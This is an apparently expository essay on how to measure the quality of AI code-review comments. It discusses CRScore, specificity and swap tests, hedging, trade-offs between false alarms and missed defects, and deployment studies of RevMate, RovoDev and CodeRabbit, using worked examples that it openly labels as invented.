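Relevance = 2 × conciseness × comprehensiveness / (conciseness + comprehensiveness)

Conciseness works like precision, comprehensiveness like recall, and relevance like F1.

Suppose the list for the `d.dial` change has four points:

- **P1:** The call now has a third argument, `false`.
- **P2:** The call doesn't show what `false` means.
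- **P3:** Other calls to `dial` may need updating.
- **P4:** The new argument may change how the connection behaves.

A reviewer posts a comment with three sentences. The similarities below are invented.

| Sentence | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A reader can't tell what this `false` controls." | **0.75** | **0.86** | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| "Please use a named constant." | 0.49 | **0.74** | 0.38 | 0.35 |
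| "Thanks for the fix!" | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Two of the three sentences match a point, so conciseness is 2/3. The comment covers two of the four points, so comprehensiveness is 1/2. Relevance is 4/7, or 0.57.

Another comment might read, "This change passes `false` as a third argument. It may affect the connection." If its sentences match P1 and P4, conciseness is 1, comprehensiveness is 1/2 and relevance is 0.67. This comment scores higher than the useful one, although it only summarises the change and adds a hedge. Such comments can score well on CRScore because many of the metric's points only describe the change.

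### Agreement with human ratings

Two raters scored about 2,600 comments from nine review systems. Naik and colleagues then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare these ratings with several automatic measures. The correlation is 1 if two measures rank the comments in the same order and about 0 if the measures are unrelated.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings of relevance |
|---|---|
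| BLEU | 0.00 |
| Magicoder as a judge | 0.27 |
| CRScore | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 0.61 |

Magicoder was much more useful for writing claims than for grading comments directly. But the raters worked from a corrected version of the same list of claims, so they too may have rewarded comments for covering descriptions of the change. Naik and colleagues reply that GPT-4o agreed with the raters even more closely when it didn't see the list. This is good evidence that the ratings weren't biased towards CRScore, but not that highly rated comments were useful.

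The matching step is also unreliable. Only 52% of the matches agreed with the raters' links between comments and points, and code quoted in a comment can inflate its similarity. For one change, a model generated the comment "Shouldn't this be `module_name.encode('ascii')`?" although the new code already contained exactly that expression. CRScore gave the comment its maximum score, but the human rater gave it the minimum.

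The threshold is also relative, because Naik and colleagues set it at the average similarity between a sentence in GPT-3.5's reviews and its closest point. Roughly half of GPT-3.5's sentences therefore had to fall below it, so the scores are better for comparing reviewers than for estimating what share of a reviewer's sentences are relevant.

### When the claims come from the diff alone

The model that writes CRScore's claims works from the code change, so it can lack the same context that the reviewer lacks. Raters checked 1,231 of its claims against the full changed files and found about 83% correct. Naik and colleagues analysed 46 of the wrong claims. The model had misread the change in 27 of them and made a wrong assumption that went beyond the change in only 9, so missing context explains a minority of the outright errors.

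A bigger problem is that the claims and the comment can contain the same error. If the claims wrongly include that `false` turns off certificate checking, a comment with the same error gets credit for relevance. A reviewer with access to the repository might correctly point out that `CreateInternodeGRPCConnection` passes `true`, but that comment would match none of the claims. CRScore could therefore score a reviewer given only the diff higher than one that also has repository context.

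The raters added few missing claims, between 2.5 and 8.9 for every 100 on the list, depending on the programming language. However, they had only the changed files, not the whole repository, so they could easily have missed claims about other files.

Some claims are also as noncommittal as the comments they are meant to test. For example, the raters couldn't verify the claim that a change "could make the code less efficient", but a comment with the same hedge would match it.

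A tester could reduce these problems by preparing one list for each change from the whole repository, having a person remove the wrong claims, and using it for every version of the prompt. The list should contain concerns about the change, not descriptions of it. With only P2 and P3 on the list, the useful comment still scores 0.57, while the summary scores 0.

### Poor examples in the training data

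Many older review models were trained on vague human comments. *DeepCRCEval* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 comments from CodeReviewer and 100 from the Tufano dataset of Java methods. It scored each comment from 1 to 10 on nine criteria based on earlier research and interviews with seven developers: readability, relevance, clear explanation, identifying the problem, actionability, completeness, specificity, pointing to the exact location, and brevity.

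| Criterion | Tufano: scored below 6 | CodeReviewer: scored below 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | 7% | 1% |
| Brevity | 4% | 0% |
| Relevance | 31% | 48% |
| Specificity | 34% | 35% |
| Actionability | 46% | 64% |
| Clear explanation | 64% | 57% |

In samples of 100 comments per dataset, 3% of the Tufano comments and 8% of the CodeReviewer comments were ideal examples for a model. Given the sample size, the true share for CodeReviewer could plausibly be between 4% and 15%.

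The standard was also strict. Besides the nine criteria, Lu and colleagues considered a comment's purpose, whether it was a question, and whether it required code outside the method or hunk. About half of the comments (45% in Tufano and 54% in CodeReviewer) needed such code. One example was "The same code has been used a few times throughout this file." This may be a good comment from someone who has read the file, but a model trained on it with only one method as input could learn to make claims about code that wasn't in its input.

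Lu and colleagues also tested five reviewers built from such data on code with known problems. Human raters gave them 7.8 to 9.6 out of 10 for readability but only 1.0 to 2.5 for specificity. In one test, two methods took the same two locks in opposite orders, so each could wait forever for the other. One reviewer commented, "Why is this needed". GPT-4, with the nine criteria in its prompt, correctly explained the problem and ranked first overall.

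This doesn't show how much of the vagueness came from the training data, because GPT-4 is also a far more capable model. The human comments in the two datasets averaged about 6.4 for specificity, so the trained reviewers were much vaguer than their examples. The test code also differed from the code some of these models were trained on. Another likely cause is that a model trained to predict probable text tends to produce comments that fit many changes.

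Fluent but uninformative comments remain a problem. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) is a benchmark that scores relevance, informativeness and expression separately. Models given a plain prompt often scored well on expression but unevenly on informativeness.

### A swap test

A vague comment fits many changes, so a judge should find it hard to tell which one it belongs to. The following test uses this idea. Both this test and the specificity score in the next part are proposals for code review, so a tester should first try them on comments that people have labelled.

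1. Remove anything that gives away the comment's origin, such as a file path.
2. Mix its diff with three others from the same project. Mark a line in each as the place where the comment would appear, because a short comment such as "typo here" depends on its position.
3. Ask a judge which diff the comment belongs to.
4. Repeat with different diffs and in a different order.

A judge that guesses blindly is right 25% of the time. Suppose another judge recognises a share *s* of the diffs, guesses blindly on the rest, and is right 70% of the time. Then *s* + 0.25(1 − *s*) = 0.70, so *s* is 60%.

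*Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (2023) used a related test, pairing a model's feedback on one paper with human feedback on another. For some papers, the other paper came from the same journal and broad field. Mostly generic feedback would overlap with human feedback on the wrong paper almost as much as on the right one.

Identifiers in a comment can make the swap test too easy. "Please make sure `d.dial` is tested" is vague, but a judge can match it to its hunk by looking for `d.dial`. The test would be harder if the alternatives were other hunks that call `d.dial` or edited copies of the same diff. In *CodeReviewQA* (2025), a model chooses the code revision that a reviewer requested, and the wrong options include altered versions of the right one. That benchmark tests the model's understanding rather than the comment's quality, but a swap test could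 use the same technique. For example, an edited copy of the `d.dial` change might pass a named constant instead of `false`. A judge could then match a complaint about the bare `false` to the original, but not a request for tests, which would fit both versions.

A good comment can also fail the test. If two of the diffs ignore an error returned by a function, a comment about the ignored error fits both. A person should therefore read some of the comments that the judge misplaces.

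### A specificity score

Instead of asking a judge to choose, a tester can measure how much more likely a comment is given its own diff than given others:

specificity = log₂ [ *p*(comment | its diff) / average *p*(comment | another diff) ].

A language model that exposes its token probabilities can supply *p*. The score is in bits, so each additional bit means the ratio doubles. The probabilities below are invented.

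| Comment | Given its own diff | Average given other diffs | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please make sure this is tested." | 0.002 | 0.0018 | 1.11 | 0.15 bits |
| "A reader can't tell what this `false` controls." | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1,000,000 | about 20 bits |

The specific comment is far less likely than the generic request for tests, even given the diff it was written for, so a model that always output the most probable comment would output the generic one.

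Research on chatbots encountered this problem a decade ago. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a model on film subtitles. Its top answer to "How old are you?" was "I don't know", while "Twenty-five" ranked much lower. They proposed choosing the reply *T* to a message *S* that maximised

log *p*(*T* | *S*) − *λ* log *p*(*T*),

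where *λ* sets the penalty for replies that are likely whatever the message. With *λ* = 1, this is the log of *p*(*T* | *S*) / *p*(*T*), which has the same form as the specificity score. A version of this rule raised the number of distinct word pairs, relative to the total number of words, from 1.4% to 6.6%.

*Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains the same idea in reverse: "I don't know" can answer almost anything, so it is hard to guess the question from it. Bayes' rule connects the two directions, and also connects the specificity score to the swap test. Suppose the comment's own diff and three others are equally likely at first. The probability that the request for tests belongs to its own diff is 0.002 / (0.002 + 3 × 0.0018), or 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For the comment about `false`, it is over 99.99%.

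Shared style or subject matter can distort such scores. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, scored reviews of research papers by how much each one helped a model predict another review of the same paper. They first had a model rewrite the reviews in a standard style, and in one version of the score they excluded anything the paper's abstract already revealed. For code review, a tester could rewrite comments in a neutral style and take the other diffs from the same project.

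A direct rating from a judge is simpler but easier to inflate. When Xu and colleagues added the same meaningless sentences to every review, GPT-4o's ratings rose significantly, but the scores from their own method did not.

### Specific but false

Qwen2.5's request to pass `tlsClientConfig` to `d.dial` would score high for specificity because few other diffs contain both names, but it is false. A summary of the change can be specific and true but still useless. A tester therefore needs to check separately whether a comment is specific, true, and useful.

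| Comment | Specific to this diff? | Consistent with the diff? | Gives the author something to do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I think we should pass the `tlsClientConfig` to the `d.dial` function." | Yes | No | Yes, but it is already done |
| "This change passes `false` to `d.dial`." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Please make sure this is tested." | No | Yes | Only in general terms |
| "A reader can't tell what this `false` controls. Please use a named constant." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

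Measures that are easier to compute have the same weakness. *Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience* (2018) examined how much of a comment consists of code elements and how similar the comment is to the changed code. Naik and colleagues point out that a model could score well on such measures by mentioning code, even incorrectly.

### Hedges

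The simplest way to measure hedging is to count words such as "may", "might" and "could", but a better test is whether the doubt in a comment matches what the prompt leaves uncertain. A hedge can be the most accurate way to express real uncertainty, and a word such as "consider" may just be polite.

| | The prompt settles the point | The prompt leaves the point open |
|---|---|---|
| **Hedged** | Unnecessary: "This call may now pass `false`." | Justified: "`false` may turn off retries, depending on how `dial` uses it." |
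| **Stated as fact** | Justified: "This call now passes `false`." | Overconfident: "`false` turns off retries." |

Whether a reviewer had a basis for a claim depends on what was in its prompt, even if the tester uses the whole repository to judge whether the claim is true. The comment "`false` turns off retries" might be true, but a reviewer given only the diff had no basis for stating it as fact.

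A justified hedge also has to make clear what is uncertain. The author can't tell from "This may cause issues" what to look up. For each hedge, annotators can write down the fact that would resolve the uncertainty, such as how `dial` uses its third argument, and label the comment vague if they can't name one.

Counting hedging words can give the wrong answer when comparing prompts with different amounts of context. Suppose a reviewer given only the diff writes 40 hedged comments, 30 of them justified. Given a fuller prompt, it writes 20, of which 5 are justified. The number of hedged comments has halved, but the number of unjustified ones has risen from 10 to 15, so the reviewer is using the added context poorly.

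### Style remarks

A style remark on an added line can still be irrelevant to the change. The diff for the `d.dial` change shows the whole call, including `hostName`, as a new line, but only `, false` is new. A word-by-word comparison would show this.

Another check is whether the same complaint applies to the old version. "Consider shortening `hostName`" applies equally to both versions, so it is off-target. There are exceptions, because a change can make old code misleading. If a function called `dialSecure` gains an option to turn off encryption, a complaint about its name is on target even though the name hasn't changed.

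The tester should then check whether a linter, a program that looks for style problems and common mistakes, already covers the complaint. *Reviewing with LLMs*, from the rustc-dev-guide for people who work on the Rust compiler, recommends using a linter or formatter where one exists. It says false positives and too much attention to trivial issues are common and exhausting failures of AI reviewers. It also suggests having the model set up a linter rule instead of looking for the same problem in every review.

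The tester can run the linter on the old and new versions of the code and keep only the new warnings. A comment that repeats one of these is relevant but redundant. If the linter has a rule covering the comment's complaint and the project has deliberately turned that rule off, the comment expresses a preference the project has already rejected.

CRScore's list of points includes warnings from tools similar to linters, so a reviewer can earn credit for repeating what the linter has already reported. If the project runs a linter on every change, the tester should remove those warnings from the list.

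## Measuring missed defects, false alarms and developers' responses

A tester has to count the defects that a reviewer missed as well as grade the comments that it posted. A reviewer that never comments posts nothing vague, off-target or hallucinated, but it also finds no defects.

### Two reviewers and ten defects

Suppose a test has ten code changes with one known defect each. A talkative reviewer posts 20 comments, a quiet one posts four, and a silent one posts none.

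| | Talkative | Quiet | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| False alarms | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Precision | 40% | 75% | undefined |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0 |

The quiet reviewer has better precision, but the talkative one has a higher F1 score because it finds far more defects.

A reviewer should post nothing on a change with no known defect. If we add 90 such changes and each reviewer keeps raising false alarms at its previous rate, the talkative one posts 108 more false alarms, spread over 70 of these changes, and the quiet one posts nine more, on nine changes.

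| All 100 changes | Talkative | Quiet | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Clean changes left without a comment | 20 of 90 | 81 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| False alarms | 120 | 10 | 0 |
| Precision | 6% | 23% | undefined |
| F1 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0 |

The quiet reviewer now has the higher F1 score, although neither reviewer has changed. The result depends on how many clean changes the test includes, so the test should have about the same proportion of clean changes as the project's real work.

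A single overall score can also reward silence. The silent reviewer responds correctly to 90 of the 100 changes, more than either of the others. It is safer to report defects found and clean changes left alone as separate figures.

The talkative reviewer finds five more defects than the quiet one and raises 110 more false alarms, or 22 for each extra defect. If a found defect adds 1 point, the talkative reviewer is better only when a false alarm subtracts less than 1/22 of a point, or about 0.045. On the ten defective changes alone, the limit was 5/11, or about 0.45.

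### When the list of known defects is incomplete

In the example, every comment without a matching known defect counts as a false alarm. But the known defects often come from human reviewers, who miss some defects. If six of the talkative reviewer's first 12 "false alarms" are real defects, its precision on the ten defective changes rises from 40% to 70%. The list of known defects also grows to 16, so the quiet reviewer's recall falls from 30% to 19%.

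Scoring an AI reviewer by how often its comments match human ones can badly underrate it. In *RovoDev Code Reviewer*, Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues (2026) evaluated Atlassian's AI reviewer on 1,468 past pull requests. It wrote at least one comment that matched a human comment in both place and meaning on only 7% of them. Yet in daily use, on a different set of pull requests, engineers acted on more than a third of its comments.

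The most direct remedy is to have experts check the extra findings, as *AACR-Bench* did. This takes time, and the resulting list favours the reviewers whose comments were checked, because a new reviewer that finds another real defect will still lose points for it. The experts should therefore check unmatched comments from every reviewer in the comparison, without knowing which reviewer wrote them.

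An option that takes less work is a separate "plausible" label, as in SWE-PRBench, but this doesn't establish whether the comment is right. A tester can then report precision as a range. If eight of 20 comments match known defects, nine are plausible and three are false, precision is between 40% and 85%.

Testers can also plant defects in working code. On the `d.dial` change, a tester could pass `true` where the connection needs `false`, with the definition of `dial` in another file. The tester then knows what the defect is and which context reveals it, so the reviewer can be tested with and without that context. Running the reviewer on the original code shows whether it flags that line even without the defect. Planted defects may be easier to spot than real ones. The original code may also contain other defects, so comments that don't match the planted defect still need checking.

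Another remedy is to score comments with tests. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turns human review comments into tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. An evaluator can have a coding model revise the change using only the automated reviewer's comments, then run the tests. This measures whether the comments lead to the fix, regardless of their wording.

A strong coding model might fix the defect from a hint as vague as "check the third argument", or with no comment at all. The tester should therefore have it revise the change without comments too, and count only the defects it fixes only when given the comments. Tests also can't assess every useful comment. A request to replace a bare `false` with a named constant doesn't change what the program does, so ordinary tests will pass whether or not the change is made.

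### Defects that caused losses at a large company

Faults that reached users are a more realistic source of known defects. In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used 45 faults that had caused losses at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. They traced each one to the merge request, or pull request, that introduced it. On average, these merge requests changed eight C++ files and added 417 lines.

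Lu and colleagues use two main measures. Key bug inclusion is the share of the 45 faults that the system found. The false alarm rate is the share of comments on each merge request that are false alarms, averaged over all 45 merge requests. Every comment that isn't about the logged fault counts as a false alarm, even if it correctly identifies another problem, so Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the true rate may be lower. The measure also can't distinguish hallucinations from nitpicks.

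**Choosing the code.** The system uses slicing, which means following the relations between lines to select the relevant code. Lu and colleagues compared four versions:

- **Original diff:** the changed code only.
- **Parent function:** the smallest function that contains the change.
- **Left flow:** the variables that the changed code assigns, traced through the function.
- **Full flow:** the same, plus the values that the changed code uses and the signatures of the functions that it calls. A signature gives a function's name and parameters but not its body.

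For the `d.dial` change, a Go version of full flow would supply the signature of `dial`. If the third parameter is named something like `retry`, the reviewer could work out what `false` probably means.

Each reviewing model scores its own comments from 1 to 7 on whether each is a nitpick, whether the problem is real and how serious it is. The system drops any comment with a score of 4 or less on either of the first two questions and keeps the most serious of the rest. A "meta-reviewer" then merges the comments from three reviewers and drops those that only one of them made. Finally, a "validator" rereads the code and scores the remaining comments again.

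The table shows the results with Llama 3.1 405B in every role. The figures for one reviewer are averages over three runs.

| Code supplied | One reviewer, no filter: found | False alarms | Three reviewers, merged: found | False alarms | After the validator: found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original diff | 23.7% | 96.7% | 13.3% | 96.7% | 11.1% | 90.1% |
| Parent function | 31.9% | 97.0% | 20.0% | 92.4% | 11.1% | 89.5% |
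| Left flow | 37.0% | 94.4% | 31.1% | 87.8% | 20.0% | 75.4% |
| Full flow | 39.3% | 94.5% | 31.1% | 89.4% | 20.0% | 78.0% |

Slicing helped the reviewer find more faults. Without filtering, even the worst run with either flow method found more faults than the best run with the diff alone. The choice of code seems to matter more than the amount, because the parent function added the most code but helped less than either flow method. However, Lu and colleagues didn't test irrelevant code of the same length.

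The evidence is weaker after filtering because the test has only 45 faults. In the merged comments, the reviewer found 14 faults with left flow and six with the diff. By an exact McNemar's test, that difference is significant at the 5% level only if at most two of the six faults found with the diff were missed with left flow. After the validator filtered the comments, nine faults remained with left flow and five with the diff, a difference that chance could easily explain.

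Lu and colleagues suggest that full flow's longer input distracts the model. The results give little support for this, since the two flow methods found the same number of faults after the system merged the comments. Full flow did produce slightly more false alarms.

The best slice may depend on the type of fault. With left flow, the reviewer caught eight of the 31 security errors and one of the 12 logic errors after validation. With the parent function, it caught one security error and four logic errors. These counts are small, but a combination of slices may be worth trying.

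The filters removed real findings along with false alarms. With left flow, the validator cut the false alarm rate from 88% to 75% but discarded five of the 14 faults the reviewers had found. Using three reviewers instead of one raised the final share of faults found from 11% to 20%, but it also raised the false alarm rate from 69% to 75%.

A system can lower its false alarm rate by not commenting, even when it misses faults. With full flow, Llama 3.1 405B as the reviewer and the smaller 70B version as the validator, the rate was only 35.6%, but the system found none of the 45 faults. Every comment was therefore a false alarm, so the rate was 100% for any merge request with a comment and 0% for any without one. An average of 35.6% implies that the system commented on 16 merge requests and not on the other 29. Every merge request contained a fault, so the system missed a fault in each of those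 29, yet each one lowered the average.

Lu and colleagues also report a combined index, the harmonic mean of the share of faults found and 100% minus the false alarm rate. The index correctly gives this combination a score of zero. However, the test has no clean merge requests, so it can't measure how often the system would correctly make no comment.

The reported improvement of up to tenfold is over four older models specially trained on review data, none of which found more than one fault. If an older model had found one more by chance, the improvement would have roughly halved, so the exact ratio means little.

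### Acceptance of comments in RevMate

Fault reports reveal what a reviewer missed, but they are rare. Most deployment studies instead measure how developers respond to the comments. An early example, *Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice* (Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues, 2024), tested a tool called RevMate for about six weeks at Mozilla and the games company Ubisoft. RevMate used GPT-4o to suggest comments to human reviewers, who decided which to publish. The 59 participants used it in 587 reviews.

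RevMate had two versions. In the code version, the model could request function definitions and more of the surrounding code. The example version instead supplied past review comments on similar changes.

| Response | Mozilla: code | Mozilla: examples | Ubisoft: code | Ubisoft: examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 7.1% | 8.6% | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Accepted or useful as a tip | 29.9% | 19.9% | 32.2% | 24.5% |
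| Rejected as incorrect | 31.8% | 34.0% | 8.0% | 21.7% |
| Rejected as trivial | 28.0% | 38.8% | 19.1% | 10.4% |

Reviewers published fewer comments from the version given extra code than from the version given past comments as examples, but they found more of them useful in some way. Olewicki and colleagues suggest that the extra code made the comments better informed, while the past comments led the model to write in a style that people would publish. A team that measured only whether reviewers published the comments would have chosen the version given past comments.

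The share of comments that reviewers rejected as incorrect measures hallucination more closely. At Ubisoft, this share was much lower for the code version, which fits the idea that missing code leads to false comments. At Mozilla, the difference was only about two percentage points. Ubisoft's reviewers also gave no verdict on about a third of the comments, and each version there had at most 17 reviewers, so a few people's habits could have affected the result. The study didn't include a version with neither addition, so it can't show how much the extra code helped by itself.

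Before showing any comments, RevMate passed them to GPT-4o again with instructions to remove praise, descriptions of the change and comments that didn't suggest a code change. Olewicki and colleagues did not test this filter separately, but it let many poor comments through. Of the comments they were shown, Mozilla's reviewers rejected 33% as incorrect and 35% as trivial.

At Ubisoft, reviewers took a median of 28 seconds to deal with a comment they accepted and 16 seconds for one they didn't. They accepted about one comment in 14, so each accepted comment took roughly four minutes, counting the time spent on the other 13. At 16 seconds each, the 22 extra false alarms per defect in the example with ten defects would take about six minutes, which is little time to spend on finding a serious defect.

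False alarms take up developers' time, and they can also lead developers to ignore the reviewer. If nobody reads its comments, its recall is zero in practice. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, one of whom said that early versions of a review bot were so noisy that people would ignore it.

### Code changes after comments by RovoDev

RovoDev posts its comments directly to the pull request. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues report that 38.7% of them led to a code change, compared with 44.45% of human comments. They counted a comment if the engineers' next commit changed the lines it referred to and resolved the issue. Most of the researchers work at Atlassian, so these are the vendor's own figures, and both percentages come from one week in July 2025. Over the year of deployment, RovoDev wrote more than 54,000 comments, or about two per pull request.

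This rate is not comparable with RevMate's 7% to 8%, which is the share of suggestions that a human reviewer chose to publish. Of the RevMate comments published at Ubisoft, 74% were on a block of code that the author later revised, about the same share as for human comments. The 74% excludes the more than nine in ten suggestions that reviewers had already discarded.

RovoDev's filters also affect its rate. A model judge first removes comments that don't fit the change. A smaller model then removes those unlikely to lead to an edit, based on more than 50,000 past comments labelled by whether engineers acted on them. This second filter should remove vague comments, because "needs improvement" doesn't tell an engineer what to edit. But it also selects for the outcome the study uses to measure success, so it may favour comments about easy fixes over comments about difficult design problems that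 nobody resolves in the next commit.

Atlassian's product page *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?* describes the tool as targeting the issues developers most often act on: readability, bugs and maintainability. Choosing issues this way could skew a reviewer. RevMate's users accepted about 18% of comments on refactoring but only 5% of those on functional problems. Refactoring isn't necessarily trivial, but a reviewer that learned only from acceptance could end up suggesting more of it and looking for fewer bugs.

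Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also compared pull requests with and without RovoDev comments. Those with RovoDev comments took a median of 14.4 hours to complete, compared with 20.7 hours for the others, and received 36% fewer human comments. The two groups may have contained different kinds of changes. Both measures also fell after Atlassian enabled the tool widely, but something else at the company could have changed at the same time. People may have commented less because they had less to find or because they looked less carefully.

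### What thumbs, replies and edits miss

Atlassian's engineers rarely clicked the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons on comments, so the ratings come from an unusual minority of cases. The ratings may also be a poor indicator of whether a comment is true, as the HalluJudge test suggested.

Replies give more detail, but they are also uncommon. Lin and colleagues collected 332,693 CodeRabbit comments from 239 projects, up to September 2025, and developers replied to only 31,073 of them (9%). Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments they replied to, rejected 56.3%, and started a discussion about the other 7.3%. The study is independent of CodeRabbit, though one of its authors also led the RovoDev study for Atlassian, which sells a competing tool.

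These percentages may be far from the rates for all comments, because a developer who agrees can simply fix the code, while one who disagrees may feel the need to explain. From the replies alone, we can tell only that developers accepted between 3% and 94% of all comments. The low figure assumes they accepted none of the comments they didn't reply to, and the high figure assumes they accepted all of them.

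Developers rejected 43% of the 17,500 unwanted comments as false positives, 24% because the code was a deliberate compromise and 18% because of personal preference. The rest were out of scope or redundant. In one case, CodeRabbit warned that a program might load new pages forever. The developer replied that the loop would stop because the server determines whether there is a next page. The changed code didn't show how the server behaved.

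CodeRabbit's comments on functional defects were invalid more often (36%) than its comments on matters such as documentation and maintainability (25%). A reviewer could therefore have fewer comments rejected as false by looking for fewer bugs.

Later edits don't depend on anyone rating or replying, but they can be misleading in other ways. The author might have changed the line anyway. A tester can estimate how often this happens by measuring how many similar lines without comments change in the next commit. Some good comments lead to no edit, for example when the author opens a ticket to fix the problem later.

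Developers can also accept a comment that is wrong. One of those interviewed by Newman and colleagues described AI comments that make no sense but seem reasonable, so that people "change the code to do it that way and introduce problems". An accepted error of this kind looks like a success in all three measures. These invented examples on the `d.dial` change show how each measure can go wrong:

| Measure | Useful comment that gets no credit | Bad comment that gets credit |
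|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | The author adds a named constant for `false` but doesn't rate the comment. | The author likes a confident warning about certificates that is false. |
| Reply | The author fixes the call without replying. | The author replies "good catch" to the false warning. |
| Later edit | The author opens a ticket to redesign `dial`. | The author changes `false` to `true` because of the false warning, which breaks the connection. |

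A tester should draw a random sample of all posted comments, including those that developers did not respond to, and have people check each one against the repository.

None of these measures can detect a defect that the reviewer didn't mention. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 54% of developers said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time, while 35% reported inaccurate comments that often. These figures are based on impressions, and developers can only report the misses they know about. To find other misses, a team can trace later faults back to the changes that caused them, as Lu and colleagues did, and check what the reviewer posted at the time.

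### Effects on review workload

In their survey, Newman and colleagues also asked about workload. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub sells an AI reviewer. Most respondents thought AI had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). Yet those who used AI for review, or saw more AI comments, did not report that it was easier to keep up with pull requests. Those who used it themselves reported slightly more difficulty (a correlation of 0.16).

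AI review could reduce workload without the survey showing it, because developers with the most to review may be the most likely to use it. Suppose busy developers use AI and rate their difficulty at 6 out of 10, but would have rated it at 8 without AI, while other developers don't use AI and rate theirs at 4. Users would then report more difficulty than non-users, although AI had reduced theirs by two points. One interviewee built a review agent after facing the prospect of spending eight hours a day on reviews. But checking AI comments may instead create more work than the comments save, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

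In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects, up to February 2026. In projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually or moved quickly to agents, reviews started by an agent or involving several agents were faster than those by people alone, but no better by the study's measures of quality.

Both results depend on unusual definitions. Zhong and colleagues measured speed as the number of days until a decision per thousand changed lines. A 200-line change that takes one day scores 5, while a 1,000-line change that takes two days scores 2 and counts as faster. Reviews with agents tended to involve larger changes, which could make them look faster than they were.

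The study measured quality by warning signs in the review process, such as a change of more than 500 lines or one reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. A bot that reviews everything triggers the second sign automatically. The study therefore doesn't show whether AI reviewers let more defects through.

A randomised trial would give clearer evidence. A company could turn on the AI reviewer for a random half of its pull requests, then compare waiting times, human comments and later faults. The main difficulty is the number of pull requests needed. If 2% of changes cause a fault and the reviewer would prevent a quarter of those faults, the trial would need about 11,000 pull requests in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
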